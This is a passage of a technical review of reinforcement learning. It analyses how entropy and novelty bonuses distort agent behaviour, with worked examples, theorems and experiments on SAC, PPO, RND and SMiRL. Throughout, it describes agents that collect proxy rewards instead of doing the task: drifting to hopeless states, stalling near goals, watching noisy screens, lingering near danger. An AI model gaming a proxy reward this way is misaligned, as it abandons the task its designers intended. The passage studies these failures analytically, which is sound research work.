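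Another common practice is to credit each token only with its own immediate reward. The student then gains nothing by ending early, because penalties on later tokens no longer count. Training can instead make responses longer. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) describes students and teachers that mark the end of a response with different special tokens. The teacher gives the student's end token a low probability, so training suppresses it and responses keep growing. Treating the two tokens as a single stop action during training restored the normal length, but only accepting either token when generating text did not. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a KL objective applied to the student's own long responses brought entropy close to zero and pushed response length towards the generation limit. Training on shorter sequences kept both entropy and length stable, with some loss of accuracy.

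## How entropy rewards steer an agent away from tasks that need precise actions

An entropy reward can change where an agent goes even when every route takes the same number of steps. In some states only a narrow range of actions works, so an agent that acts well there has low entropy and earns little entropy reward, or even a negative one. In a state where the agent can no longer succeed, its actions make no difference, so it can earn the full entropy reward by acting at random. If the entropy weight α is large enough, the failed state has the higher soft value, and the agent learns to go there.

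### A precise task and a hopeless one

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem of two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the good state, the agent earns +1 if its second number is between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it earns −1 whatever number it picks. If only the task reward counts, the best plan is to go to the good state and pick a number near zero.

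With continuous actions, the soft value of a state is α log ∫ exp(Q/α) da. At α = 1 this gives

V(good) = log( 0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰ ) = −0.609

V(bad) = log( 2 e⁻¹ ) = −0.307

After discounting by γ = 0.99, going to the good state is worth −0.603 and going to the bad state −0.304.

The term with e⁻²⁰ is negligible, so the agent in the good state almost always picks a number in the permitted range and earns +1. But a uniform choice within that range has an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61, which brings the total to −0.61. In the bad state, the reward of −1 plus an entropy of 0.69 totals −0.31. The agent therefore assigns the precise task a lower value even though it can do it. Raising the penalty for a miss from 20 to 2,000 would not help, because the agent hardly ever misses.

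The exact soft-optimal policy chooses the bad state 57% of the time. SAC did worse. Its policy at each state is a single bell curve squashed into the range from −1 to 1. At the first decision, the curve's centre settled in the middle of the positive half, so nearly every episode ended with a reward of −1. Zhang and colleagues ran PPO without an entropy bonus, and it learned to go to the good state.

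The bell curve also widens the gap between the two values. It has to be much narrower than the permitted range to keep its tails away from the −20 penalty, which lowers its entropy further. Zhang and colleagues report values of −1.696 and −0.485 under SAC's learned policies. Recalculating from their reported means and widths gives about −1.19 and −0.31, a smaller gap with the same ordering.

### Where the preference switches

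Without the negligible term, the two soft values at any α are

V(good) = 1 + α log 0.2

V(bad) = −1 + α log 2

The two states' values are equal at α = 2/ln 10, about 0.87, where 2 is the difference in task reward and ln 10 is the difference in entropy between choosing from the whole range and choosing from a tenth of it. At α = 0.2 the values are 0.68 and −0.86, and the soft-optimal policy goes to the bad state about once in 2,000 episodes.

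But if every reward were a fifth as large, the agent would fail at α = 0.2 exactly as it now fails at α = 1. Zhang and colleagues also prove that for any α above zero, the bad state can be given a reward that makes the soft agent choose wrongly while an ordinary agent still chooses correctly. With the numbers here, that reward must lie between 1 − α ln 10 and 1. At α = 0.2, for example, the agent would choose a certain 0.6 in a state where it can act freely over +1 in a state that demands precision.

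Steering a vehicle or flying a drone takes many precise actions in a row. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate this case, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose the good branch requires k consecutive choices from a tenth of the range, while the bad branch also lasts k steps but accepts anything. The final rewards are still +1 and −1. Ignoring discounting, every step adds ln 10 to the entropy gap, so the preference switches at

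α = 2 / (k ln 10) ≈ 0.87 / k

The threshold for α is 0.17 for five steps, 0.087 for ten and 0.0087 for a hundred. At α = 0.2, the agent takes the good branch if that branch requires four precise steps, but takes the bad branch if the good one requires five. Discounting lowers the threshold slightly, because the final reward arrives after most of the entropy rewards.

Each extra motor that needs precise control adds to the entropy lost, just as each extra step does. A robot that must keep each of four motors within a tenth of its range loses 4 ln 10, or about 9.2 nats, of entropy in a single step.

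### Building a trap into any environment

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example with a construction that they call the entropic bifurcation extension. It starts from any environment with continuous actions and any state s in it, and it changes what follows s:

1. For every state s′ that can follow s, add an intermediate state and a new terminal state.
2. Redirect the actions at s. An action that used to lead to s′ now leads to the matching intermediate state, with the same probability.
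3. Divide the actions at each intermediate state into two intervals. Actions in the first interval lead on to s′, and actions in the second end the episode.
4. Pay a reward of (1 − γ)V(s′) for going on to s′, where V(s′) is the value of s′. Choose the reward at the new terminal state freely.

The payment in the last step compensates for the delay. Going on is worth (1 − γ)V(s′) + γV(s′), which is V(s′), the same as before. An ordinary agent's best policy therefore stays the same, provided that the terminal reward is too low to make quitting attractive. For a maximum-entropy agent, the intermediate state has the soft value

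α log( |A₁| exp(Q₁/α) + |A₂| exp(Q₂/α) )

where |A₁| and |A₂| are the lengths of the two intervals, Q₁ is the value of going on and Q₂ is the value of ending. A narrow first interval and a harsh terminal reward make this soft value low. A wide second interval can make it high even when the terminal reward is poor. By adjusting the lengths and the terminal reward, the designer can produce any soft value at all.

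The rest of the proof works backwards from the behaviour the designer wants. A maximum-entropy agent follows a policy π at s when its action values are Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) plus a constant. The designer can therefore pick any π, calculate the action values it requires, and set the intermediate states to produce them. This proves the theorem that the maximum-entropy policy at s can be made to follow any distribution over the actions without changing behaviour at the other original states. As a corollary, applying the extension at every state can make the best maximum-entropy policy score as badly as the worst policy in the original environment, while the best ordinary policy keeps its original score.

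More data or better exploration would not prevent this failure, because the theorem describes the policy that training reaches when it works perfectly. However, the environments are constructed, and the theorem does not establish how often natural tasks contain such traps. The designer also builds each trap for a known α. Once the environment is fixed, lowering α far enough restores the right preference, and in the two-decision problem any α below 0.87 is low enough. The designer has complete control over the policy only if different actions at s lead to different next states, because an inserted state cannot make the agent prefer one of two actions that both lead to it.

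### A cap for finite action sets

With finitely many actions, the earlier bound applies: the agent loses at most α log|A|/(1 − γ) of task return. In symbols, let J(π) be a policy's discounted task return and H(π) its total discounted entropy, with π* the best policy for the task and π_α the best policy once entropy counts. Then

J(π*) ≤ J(π*) + αH(π*) ≤ J(π_α) + αH(π_α) ≤ J(π_α) + α log|A| / (1 − γ)

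The first inequality relies on entropy never being negative. The bound is a standard result that appears in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) and in the tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

For α = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and the 18 actions of an Atari joystick, the cap on the loss is 0.01 × 2.89/0.01, or about 2.9. A loss of that size is trivial in a game worth thousands of points, but it exceeds the entire reward in a game that gives a single point for winning at the end. The number of actions matters less than α or γ because the cap depends on its logarithm, which is only 11.5 even for a language model choosing among 100,000 tokens.

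The actual loss is often far below the cap. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that, for finite states and actions, the loss shrinks exponentially as 1/α grows, at a rate that depends on the problem. For example, in a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0, the soft policy picks the worse action with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/α)). At α = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.00005 and the cap is 0.07. At α = 1, the loss is 0.27 and the cap is 0.69. The entropy reward therefore causes very little loss while α is small compared with the differences in value between actions, but the loss rises quickly once the two are of similar size.

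The same kind of trap can occur with finite action sets, because a state with more actions allows more entropy. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) describes an agent that can either leave by a direct exit or go to a second state with n exits. All routes give the same task reward. The entropy bonus adds α log n to the second state's soft value, so without discounting the agent takes the direct exit with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 1% when n = 99.

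In a larger test, an agent started in one corner of an n-dimensional grid with the goal in the opposite corner. Every step before the goal carried a penalty of 1, and the agent could move up or down in any dimension, which gives 2n actions. At α = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, soft Q-learning took a very long time to reach the goal once n exceeded 6. The sign rule for ending an episode predicts this threshold. With 12 actions, a uniform policy receives an entropy reward of 0.4 × ln 12, or 0.99, per step, just below the penalty. With 14 actions it receives 1.06, so the net reward for each step of wandering is positive.

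Mohammadpour and colleagues correct for the number of actions by dividing α by log|A(s)|, where A(s) is the set of actions available in state s. A uniform choice then earns the same entropy reward in every state. This removes the incentive to seek states with more actions, but it doesn't help when two states have equally many actions and only one requires precision, as in the problem of Zhang and colleagues.

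### Why continuous actions have no cap

The proof of the cap fails at its first inequality when actions are continuous, because differential entropy can be negative and adding αH(π*) can then lower the score of the best task policy. If only a fraction w of the action range is acceptable in the good state, the entropy gap is ln(1/w) per step. The gap is 2.3 nats when a tenth of the range is acceptable and 6.9 nats when a thousandth is. It grows without limit as w approaches zero, whereas with a finite set of actions it cannot exceed log|A|.

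Many continuous tasks have no sharp boundary between right and wrong actions, and in these the loss of task reward can be small. Suppose an action a earns a reward of −ca², so the best action is zero and a larger c demands more precision. Ignoring the limits of the action range, the soft policy is a bell curve with variance α/(2c), and its expected loss of task reward is α/2 for any c. But the soft value of the state is (α/2) log(πα/c), where π is the number 3.14, and it falls by 2.3α each time the required precision makes the curve ten times narrower. The agent therefore performs well enough in a state that demands precision, but its incentive to avoid that state grows as the required precision increases.

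No formula based only on α, γ and the size of the action range covers every continuous task. *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (2024) cites error rates of order α log(1/α), which vanish as α goes to zero, for two kinds of problem with one-dimensional actions.

### A vehicle, a quadrotor and a quadruped

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in three simulated control tasks. A wheeled vehicle with tyres that could slip had to follow a curved track at constant speed. A quadrotor had to follow a simple path while the agent set the speed of each of its four rotors. A small quadruped, modelled on the open-source OpenCat robot, had to walk using eight joints. The team trained SAC with α = 0.2 and PPO with no entropy bonus, using five random seeds. PPO did better on all three tasks.

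In a simplified version of the quadrotor task, two rotors were switched off and the agent controlled only thrust and pitch. SAC learned this version quickly but always failed with all four rotors active, while PPO could still learn the full task. The theory predicts this result if stabilising the full quadrotor takes more precision. However, the full version also has more actions and more complicated dynamics, and either could also explain why SAC failed.

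To isolate the role of entropy, Zhang and colleagues trained two value networks on SAC's own data, one that included future entropy rewards and one that counted only task reward. They compared the two at moments when the next action was critical. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, the values that included entropy were highest for steering left and driving on, which took it further off course. The task-only values were highest in a small region of actions that steered it back while braking, and PPO had learned such an action. At a similar moment for the quadrotor, SAC applied too little upward thrust to resist gravity, while PPO increased the thrust of the rear rotor and flew back towards the path.

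These comparisons are better evidence for the mechanism than the final scores, because the two networks differed only in whether their value estimates included entropy. But the comparisons cover only a few selected states. The task-only network's estimates are also for an agent that follows SAC's policy afterwards, so the action with the highest estimate is not necessarily the best possible one.

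### When the distortion helps

On three other tasks, SAC beat PPO, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same distortion. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, they examined a state from the middle of training. The task-only values were higher for a stable pose, while the soft values were higher for leaning forward, a risky move that the agent could not yet exploit. SAC leaned forward, which made higher rewards reachable, and it went on to learn the task.

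Obstacle2D shows how an agent without an entropy bonus can get stuck. The agent starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (3, 0), but a wall between them extends two units to either side. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal, plus 500 for reaching it, and loses 200 for hitting the wall. A single step is long enough to clear the end of the wall, but PPO learned to move straight ahead and stop in front of the wall because this brought an immediate reward for progress.

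PPO's policy rarely sampled the better actions near both ends of the wall, and it sampled them even less as its actions narrowed during training around the spot in front of the wall. SAC's entropy reward kept its actions varied enough to find a way round. In Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing upright and balance using a motor at its elbow. Both algorithms learned the swing, but PPO's actions again narrowed too early, and the arm kept falling from the top. SAC learned a torque that cancelled the arm's momentum.

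Zhang and colleagues regard PPO's shrinking variance as a strength in the vehicle, quadrotor and quadruped tasks, because PPO could improve a workable action in small steps without random actions pulling it away. They set PPO's entropy coefficient to zero, so their results do not show whether a small entropy bonus in the policy update would have helped PPO get unstuck in Obstacle2D without harming it on the quadrotor.

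### Tuning α automatically

Zhang and colleagues also ran SAC with automatic tuning of α. The tuning improved SAC's scores on some of the tasks that require precision, but SAC never overtook PPO on them. The average returns for each algorithm, with standard deviations, are below. Higher returns are better. SQL is soft Q-learning, and AdaEnt is a correction described in the next part.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
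|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |
| SQL | −2715 ± 453 | −6083 ± 1632 | 2998 ± 158 |
| SQL-AdaEnt | −2078 ± 267 | −4499 ± 864 | 3116 ± 25 |

Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor and Hopper, though with five seeds and wide spreads the differences are uncertain. The results are probably mixed because tuning changes α for all states at once. The usual target for a quadrotor with four action dimensions is an average entropy of −4. Keeping all four rotors within a tenth of their range limits the entropy to −6.4 or less. If most states on a good flight need that much precision, the policy's average entropy falls below the target and the algorithm raises α. The policy can then reach the target by spending time in states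 where precision no longer matters, including those where the quadrotor is already falling.

The entropy target can even be impossible to meet. In an example from Mohammadpour and colleagues, an action is limited to between −0.005 and 0.005. Its differential entropy cannot exceed log 0.01, or −4.6, which is below the usual one-dimensional target of −1. The algorithm would then raise α without limit. They propose setting the target between the highest possible entropy and the lowest reasonable for the task, so that it adapts to the action range.

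The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more conservative entropy target for safety-critical control, or a separate safety layer. *Mind Your Entropy* supports a lower target for robots that random actions easily topple. Its method, DSAC-E, learns separate values for task reward and entropy, and adjusts α, the weight on entropy, so that entropy over the whole trajectory meets a budget. For two such simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d, the budget corresponds to −20 nats per action dimension instead of the usual −1, which leaves almost no randomness.

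On Humanoid, the average return with this method rose from 11,382 at the usual entropy budget to 12,542 at the twentyfold budget, then fell to 11,747 at the thirtyfold budget. The baseline, which adjusts entropy step by step rather than over the whole trajectory, gained less from the twentyfold budget, rising from 10,829 to 11,455. *Mind Your Entropy* used the stricter budget only on these two of its eight tasks, so someone had to recognise in advance where precision mattered.

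### Correcting entropy state by state

SAC-AdaEnt, which Zhang and colleagues built to test their explanation, decides separately for each state whether to count future entropy. It trains the soft and task-only value networks together. At each state in a training batch, it samples several actions from the current policy, evaluates them with both networks, and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists of values. The policy update uses the soft values if the similarity is above a threshold and the task-only values otherwise. The update keeps its entropy term in either case, so in states where it uses the task-only values, SAC-AdaEnt works much like SACLite.

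SAC-AdaEnt roughly halved the quadrotor's negative return and visibly corrected its path. The vehicle also improved on average, though the results for SAC and SAC-AdaEnt overlap widely. On Hopper, Obstacle2D and Acrobot, SAC-AdaEnt kept most of SAC's advantage. Similar gains for soft Q-learning suggest the problem is not specific to SAC.

Zhang and colleagues do not present SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm. A reliable comparison needs good value estimates across the whole action space, which are unrealistic when there are many action dimensions. The similarity measure can also miss a conflict when all the values are large and negative. In the two-decision problem, the soft values are −0.603 and −0.304 and the best task-only values are 0.99 and −0.99. Their cosine similarity is −0.31, so the algorithm would detect the conflict. If every value were lower by 100, the rankings would still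 disagree, but the similarity would be 0.9999. Long tasks with a penalty at each step often have large negative values, so the threshold would need careful adjustment for each task.

### Other reasons why SAC may lose to PPO

A higher score for PPO is not enough alone to show that the entropy bonus caused SAC's lower score, because the two algorithms differ in much more than entropy. SAC reuses old data and depends heavily on learned action values, while PPO learns from recent data and limits the size of each policy change.

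Work on legged robots points to several other causes. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) got SAC to perform as well as PPO on a broad range of simulated walking tasks, from quadrupeds to humanoids, without changing the reward functions written for PPO. It corrected the scale of the action space, changed how SAC handles episodes cut off by a time limit, and passed rewards back over several steps at a time. The blog series *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* also traces SAC's failures to task design and implementation. SAC first showed signs of learning after the author narrowed the action limits, and the second part describes tuning it until it learned as fast as PPO. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which trained humanoid robots with a version of SAC, also lists the choice of action limits as one of the challenges.

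Action limits also affect how much entropy an agent gives up by acting precisely. If a joint's permitted range is ten times wider than it needs to be, the useful movements fill a tenth as much of it, and acting precisely gives up a further 2.3 nats per joint. Narrowing the limits therefore reduces the entropy advantage of states where the agent can act freely. None of these works measured whether narrower limits helped for this reason, and the other corrections have no such connection with entropy.

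SAC can also outperform PPO on tasks that demand accuracy. In *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), a simulated space robot with two arms had to reach targets with coordinated movements. SAC exceeded 80% success with all five random seeds, while PPO never reached that rate in four million steps. PPO learned to loiter and collect reward, and changing the discount factor, the training budget and the reward did not fix this. *PPO vs. SAC* cautions against ranking the two algorithms in general from this result. A task that needs an accurate final movement is a trap of the kind that Zhang and colleagues describe only if the agent also has an alternative where it can act more freely, and the difference in task reward is small enough for entropy to outweigh it.

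Experiments that change only the entropy term give cleaner evidence. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) tested a version of SAC for finite action sets on video games. The default algorithm did well on some games but failed on others, such as Alien and BeamRider, where policy entropy collapsed. Adjusting α more slowly improved the results. Removing entropy from the value estimates while keeping it in the policy update solved the problem without that tuning. This confirms that entropy in the value estimates can do harm by itself. However, this failure involved too little randomness, which makes it different from the attraction to hopeless states.

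### Is this only a trade-off that the designer chose?

OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, a guide to the algorithm, states that SAC maximises a trade-off between expected return and randomness. On this view, the agent that takes the bad branch has made no mistake, because its designer chose to give it a reward of α for each nat of entropy and it found the best policy under that objective. Goodhart's law would not apply, because nobody mistook entropy for task performance.

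The objection is sound when a designer wants noise tolerance for its own sake. A delivery robot that takes a wide path instead of a slightly shorter one along a ledge sensibly gives up some reward for protection against slips. But the agent in the two-decision problem gets no such benefit. Every action in the bad state earns −1, so the agent has nothing left to discover there and no better outcome to protect. This is a Goodhart failure in the ordinary sense, because the entropy reward was meant as a proxy for exploration and robustness, and here the agent collects it without achieving either.

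The designer also has to use one coefficient, α, to set both how much the agent explores in unfamiliar states and how much reward it gives up by acting precisely in critical ones. The agent needed randomness to get past the wall in Obstacle2D but had to avoid it to keep the quadrotor in the air, and a single task can require both. If finding the route takes an α of at least 0.2, and following it takes ten precise steps of the kind calculated above, which require an α below 0.087, then no fixed value works. Lowering α during training can work, provided the agent has not already settled into avoiding the precise route.

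## Novelty and curiosity bonuses that compete with the task

A novelty bonus depends on where the agent ends up, not on how randomly it acts, so it is more useful than an entropy reward when random actions almost never reach a reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and a bonus for reaching new places gives the agent something to learn from in between. But some bonuses never run out, so the agent can keep collecting them without ever doing the task.

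### Three ways to compute the bonus

A count bonus is usually β/√n or β/n, where n is the number of visits to the state, including the current one. For large environments, designers derive a "pseudo-count" from a model of how common each kind of observation is, so that visits to similar states also raise the count.

A prediction-error bonus, often called curiosity, relies on a model that predicts what the agent will observe next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the squared error

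‖ f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

Here φ condenses an observation x into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and f predicts the next features from the current observation and action. Because f trains on the agent's own experience, its error shrinks in familiar situations.

Random network distillation (RND) does not predict the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave a neural network g random weights, froze it, and trained a second network ĝ to copy its output on the observations the agent meets. The bonus is the copying error:

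‖ ĝ(x) − g(x) ‖²

To check that this error tracks novelty, they trained ĝ on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a few examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the digit's share of the training data rose.

A prediction can be wrong because the model has seen few similar cases, because the outcome is random, because the model is too limited, or because training has not found the best fit. Only the first cause reflects novelty. Random network distillation (RND) avoids the second and third causes because its target network g always gives the same output for the same input, and its predictor network ĝ can have the same structure as g.

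An agent can earn any of these bonuses without making progress on the task. If visit counts reset each episode, the agent can visit the same places every time. If the bonus is prediction error, the agent can watch something unpredictable. Under RND, the agent can return to situations that remain rare in its experience because they are dangerous or hard to reach.

### How large a bonus outweighs the goal

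Suppose an agent stands next to a goal that pays R and ends the episode, and that staying put earns a bonus b per step. Waiting t steps before finishing is worth

b(1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹) + γᵗR = b(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ) + γᵗR

This exceeds R exactly when b/(1 − γ) is greater than R, which is the earlier condition for reward inflation with novelty in place of entropy. The condition does not depend on t, so if delaying by one step increases the return, a longer delay increases it more, and never finishing gives the highest return.

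With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the break-even bonus is 0.01 per step. A constant bonus of 0.02 makes staying worth 2, so the agent never takes the goal. Designers often raise γ to make distant goals count for more, but this also lowers the break-even bonus, to 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

A decaying bonus makes the agent wait only for a limited time. Suppose the n-th step of waiting earns a bonus of 0.1/√n, which starts at ten times the break-even level of 0.01. Waiting is worthwhile only while the bonus exceeds that level, so the agent waits for 99 steps and then finishes the task. If n counts visits over all of training, this delay happens only once. If the count restarts with each episode, the agent waits 99 steps every time, and its discounted task return stays at 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, instead of 1, however long it trains.

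Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, studied this kind of stalling in DoorKey, an 8×8 grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. They paid a bonus of β/n, with counts that restarted each episode. The agent can stall by turning left and right on the spot. If it has already spent n steps on its current tile, stalling for t more steps beats the most efficient action when

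1 − γᵗ < Σₖ βγᵏ / (n + k + 1), with k running from 0 to t − 1

For a single step, this condition reduces to β/(n + 1) > 1 − γ. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it never holds. With β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, it holds for n = 1, 2 and 3, so the agent gains by spending three extra steps on a tile.

The trained agents' results fit this calculation. At the first setting, episodes averaged 37.3 steps with the bonus and 35.9 without it. At the second, they averaged 62.0 steps with the bonus and about 36 with other methods. But without any bonus, the agent almost never reached the goal at the second setting, so the bonus helped it learn the task, even though the solution it learned was slow.

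Burda and colleagues removed part of the incentive to stay in an episode by letting the bonus continue across episodes. If novelty is still available after a restart, an agent that finishes loses only the difference between the novelty it leaves behind and the novelty at the start of the next episode. In their curiosity study, agents still avoided dying in games, because death returned them to an opening they could already predict well.

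Unlike the novelty bonus, the task reward should be summed only within an episode. If it were summed across episodes, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die, and repeat the cycle. Burda and colleagues therefore learned separate values for the two rewards in their RND work and added them. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents found more rooms when the bonus was summed across episodes, but their game scores were similar.

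### The noisy television

A television showing static is the standard example of a bonus that never decays. Suppose the bonus is the model's squared prediction error, and one pixel takes a random brightness between 0 and 1 at every step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12, or 0.083, however long the model trains. At γ = 0.99, watching this pixel forever is worth 8.3, compared with 1 for a goal worth 1 reached immediately. Visit counts do not solve the problem either, as with the earlier machine with a random display, because a screen of just 100 random black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states.

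Burda and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D maze by adding a television that the agent could control. They concluded that an agent that controls a source of randomness can reward itself without making progress.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) isolates the effect in a grid of six connected rooms, where one action fills about half of the agent's next observation with random integers. Without this action, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors visited more states than an agent with no bonus, but the number of states it visited fell sharply when the action was available. A second agent, which estimated how much of its error came from noise and discounted that part, explored almost as well as before.

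Noise of this kind also occurs in environments not designed as tests. Forbes and colleagues cite a project to train an agent to play Pokémon, where the game's animated scenery had a similar effect.

A novelty bonus can also distract an agent when nothing in the environment is random. Forbes and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where the best route takes 13 steps. Without a bonus, the agent found this route in about 500 episodes. With an RND bonus, it needed about 4,000 episodes to reach similar returns, and its final route was longer than necessary. Each move on the grid always had the same outcome, although they call this a textbook noisy-television problem. The bonus lasted because they deliberately slowed the predictor's learning so that its error would not vanish before the test ended. The result therefore shows what a persistent bonus can do, but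 it is weak evidence of how long an RND bonus normally lasts.

The curiosity study also contains the best evidence in favour of these bonuses. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 environments with no task reward. When the curious agents used features chosen to reflect what they could control, they scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns, so an agent looking for novelty also scores points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games so that progress shows the player something new. In games where novelty and score had little connection, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones.

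### Dangerous states and hard games

RND can favour the wrong states even when outcomes are predictable. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus rose sharply when the agent picked up an object or passed an obstacle, but also when it lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Burda and colleagues saw agents linger beside deadly skulls once the easy rewards had run out, and called this "dancing with skulls". Close encounters with a skull are rare in the agent's experience because most end quickly, so the predictor has had little training on them.

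This habit appeared in a method that otherwise worked very well. Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the game's first level, and an agent trained on the bonus alone found 21 in one run. The bonus led to most of the exploration the task required, but then kept rewarding unnecessary danger.

Later tests cast doubt on how general the gains were. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) changed only the bonus and used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, throughout. Recent bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge and the other Atari games known to be hard to explore. On easier games, they sometimes lowered scores and could do worse than ε-greedy exploration, which occasionally takes a random action.

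The two results are compatible because Burda and colleagues used a different algorithm, PPO, and trained it on almost two billion frames in most experiments. But the comparison suggests that part of RND's success came from the rest of its training setup. It also shows that a bonus can hurt performance in games where exploration is not difficult.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

An agent can change how it plays in ways its score doesn't show. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared where agents spent their time. The researchers trained PPO agents on five grid tasks, with ten runs for each combination of task and bonus. One agent had no bonus, and the others had a count bonus, a prediction-error bonus or a bonus equal to the policy's entropy. They tuned the weight of each bonus separately for each task.

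Their measure, policy divergence, compares the share of time two agents spend on each tile and adds up the differences. It is 0 if the shares match and 2 if the agents never use the same tile. Half the divergence is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend on different tiles to match the other.

On FourRooms, where the start and the goal change each time, the divergence from the agent without a bonus was 0.62 with the count bonus, 0.76 with prediction error and 0.84 with entropy. All three bonuses lowered the average reward. Maps of the agents' movements showed that the entropy and prediction-error agents spent much of their time searching inside rooms instead of moving on to find the goal. On a task that required opening a red door and then a blue one, the divergence with the entropy bonus was 0.99. The agent learned to open the red door but appeared to ignore the blue one.

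A large divergence is not always bad. On the small DoorKey task, agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, while agents with the count bonus succeeded in all ten. On a 16×16 version, agents with the count bonus succeeded in four runs and those without a bonus in none. The agent without a bonus was also often inefficient, so diverging from its behaviour could be an improvement. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues do not report how much two agents without a bonus differ from each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the divergence comes from the bonus rather than chance in training.

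### Rewarding familiar states instead

Some researchers reverse the sign of the bonus and reward the agent for reaching states that it expects. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, fitted a probability model p to the states seen so far in the current episode and paid the agent

rₜ = log p(sₜ)

The reward is the log of the state's probability under the model, so familiar states give higher rewards. Suppose the model is a table of frequencies, and the agent has spent nine of its last ten steps in state A and one in state B. Staying in A gives a reward of log 0.9, or −0.11, while going to B gives log 0.1, or −2.30. If nothing else in the environment changes, the best policy is to stay in A.

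In an environment that changes by itself, an agent that does nothing can end up in unfamiliar states. In Tetris, for example, blocks keep falling, and an idle agent soon faces a cluttered board it has never seen. Berseth and colleagues trained an agent to minimise surprise, and it learned to clear rows and survive about as well as one trained on the true reward. Agents trained with prediction error or RND built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In a version of the shooting game Doom, the surprise-minimising agent dodged fireballs. In another test, a surprise-minimising simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff, while novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off.

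A SMiRL agent, which is rewarded for avoiding surprise, can accept surprise now to reduce it later. In one maze, the agent searched for doors whose positions changed from episode to episode, because they led to a room where its pursuers could not follow. A novelty bonus can help with this search. SMiRL measures surprise within an episode, while the usual novelty bonuses measure it against all of training, so an agent can earn both rewards. On a moving treadmill, adding a novelty bonus helped a humanoid agent find a better walking gait.

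### Letting the agent choose the sign

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewarding surprise with penalising it in two simple environments. In a static maze, the surprise-maximising agent learned to reach the goal, while the surprise-minimising agent stood still. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-minimising agent caught them, because fewer butterflies meant fewer changes, and the surprise-maximising agent avoided them.

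Their adaptive agent picks a sign at the start of each episode and never sees the task reward. It compares the entropy H of the states it visited with the entropy H₀ for a random agent:

score = |H − H₀| / H₀

A bandit algorithm favours the sign with the larger score while still sometimes trying the other. The idea is that an agent must be controlling something if it shifts entropy far from the random level in either direction.

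The adaptive agent chose to maximise surprise in the maze and to minimise it in Tetris and in a large, sparse butterfly field, and it performed well on all three tasks. But its score measures control over entropy, which may not help with the task. Suppose a random agent has an entropy of 100, and the trained agent can lower it to 60 or raise it to 120. The scores are the changes divided by the random agent's entropy, 0.4 and 0.2, so the agent minimises entropy. If butterflies are so dense that even a random agent catches most of them, the random agent's entropy might be 30, and the trained agent might lower it to 25 or raise it to 60. The scores are then 0.17 and 1.0, so the agent learns to raise entropy by avoiding butterflies.

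Hugessen and colleagues observed this reversal at high butterfly densities, where the adaptive agent scored low on the task. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, a random agent and one trained on the game's score had similar state entropy, so neither a bonus nor a penalty on entropy was a good guide to the task. A designer who knows the task can often choose between them better than a rule based on entropy alone.

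### Potential-based shaping

Other methods keep the bonus but try to leave the best policy for the task unchanged. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that this works for extra rewards of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

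= γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

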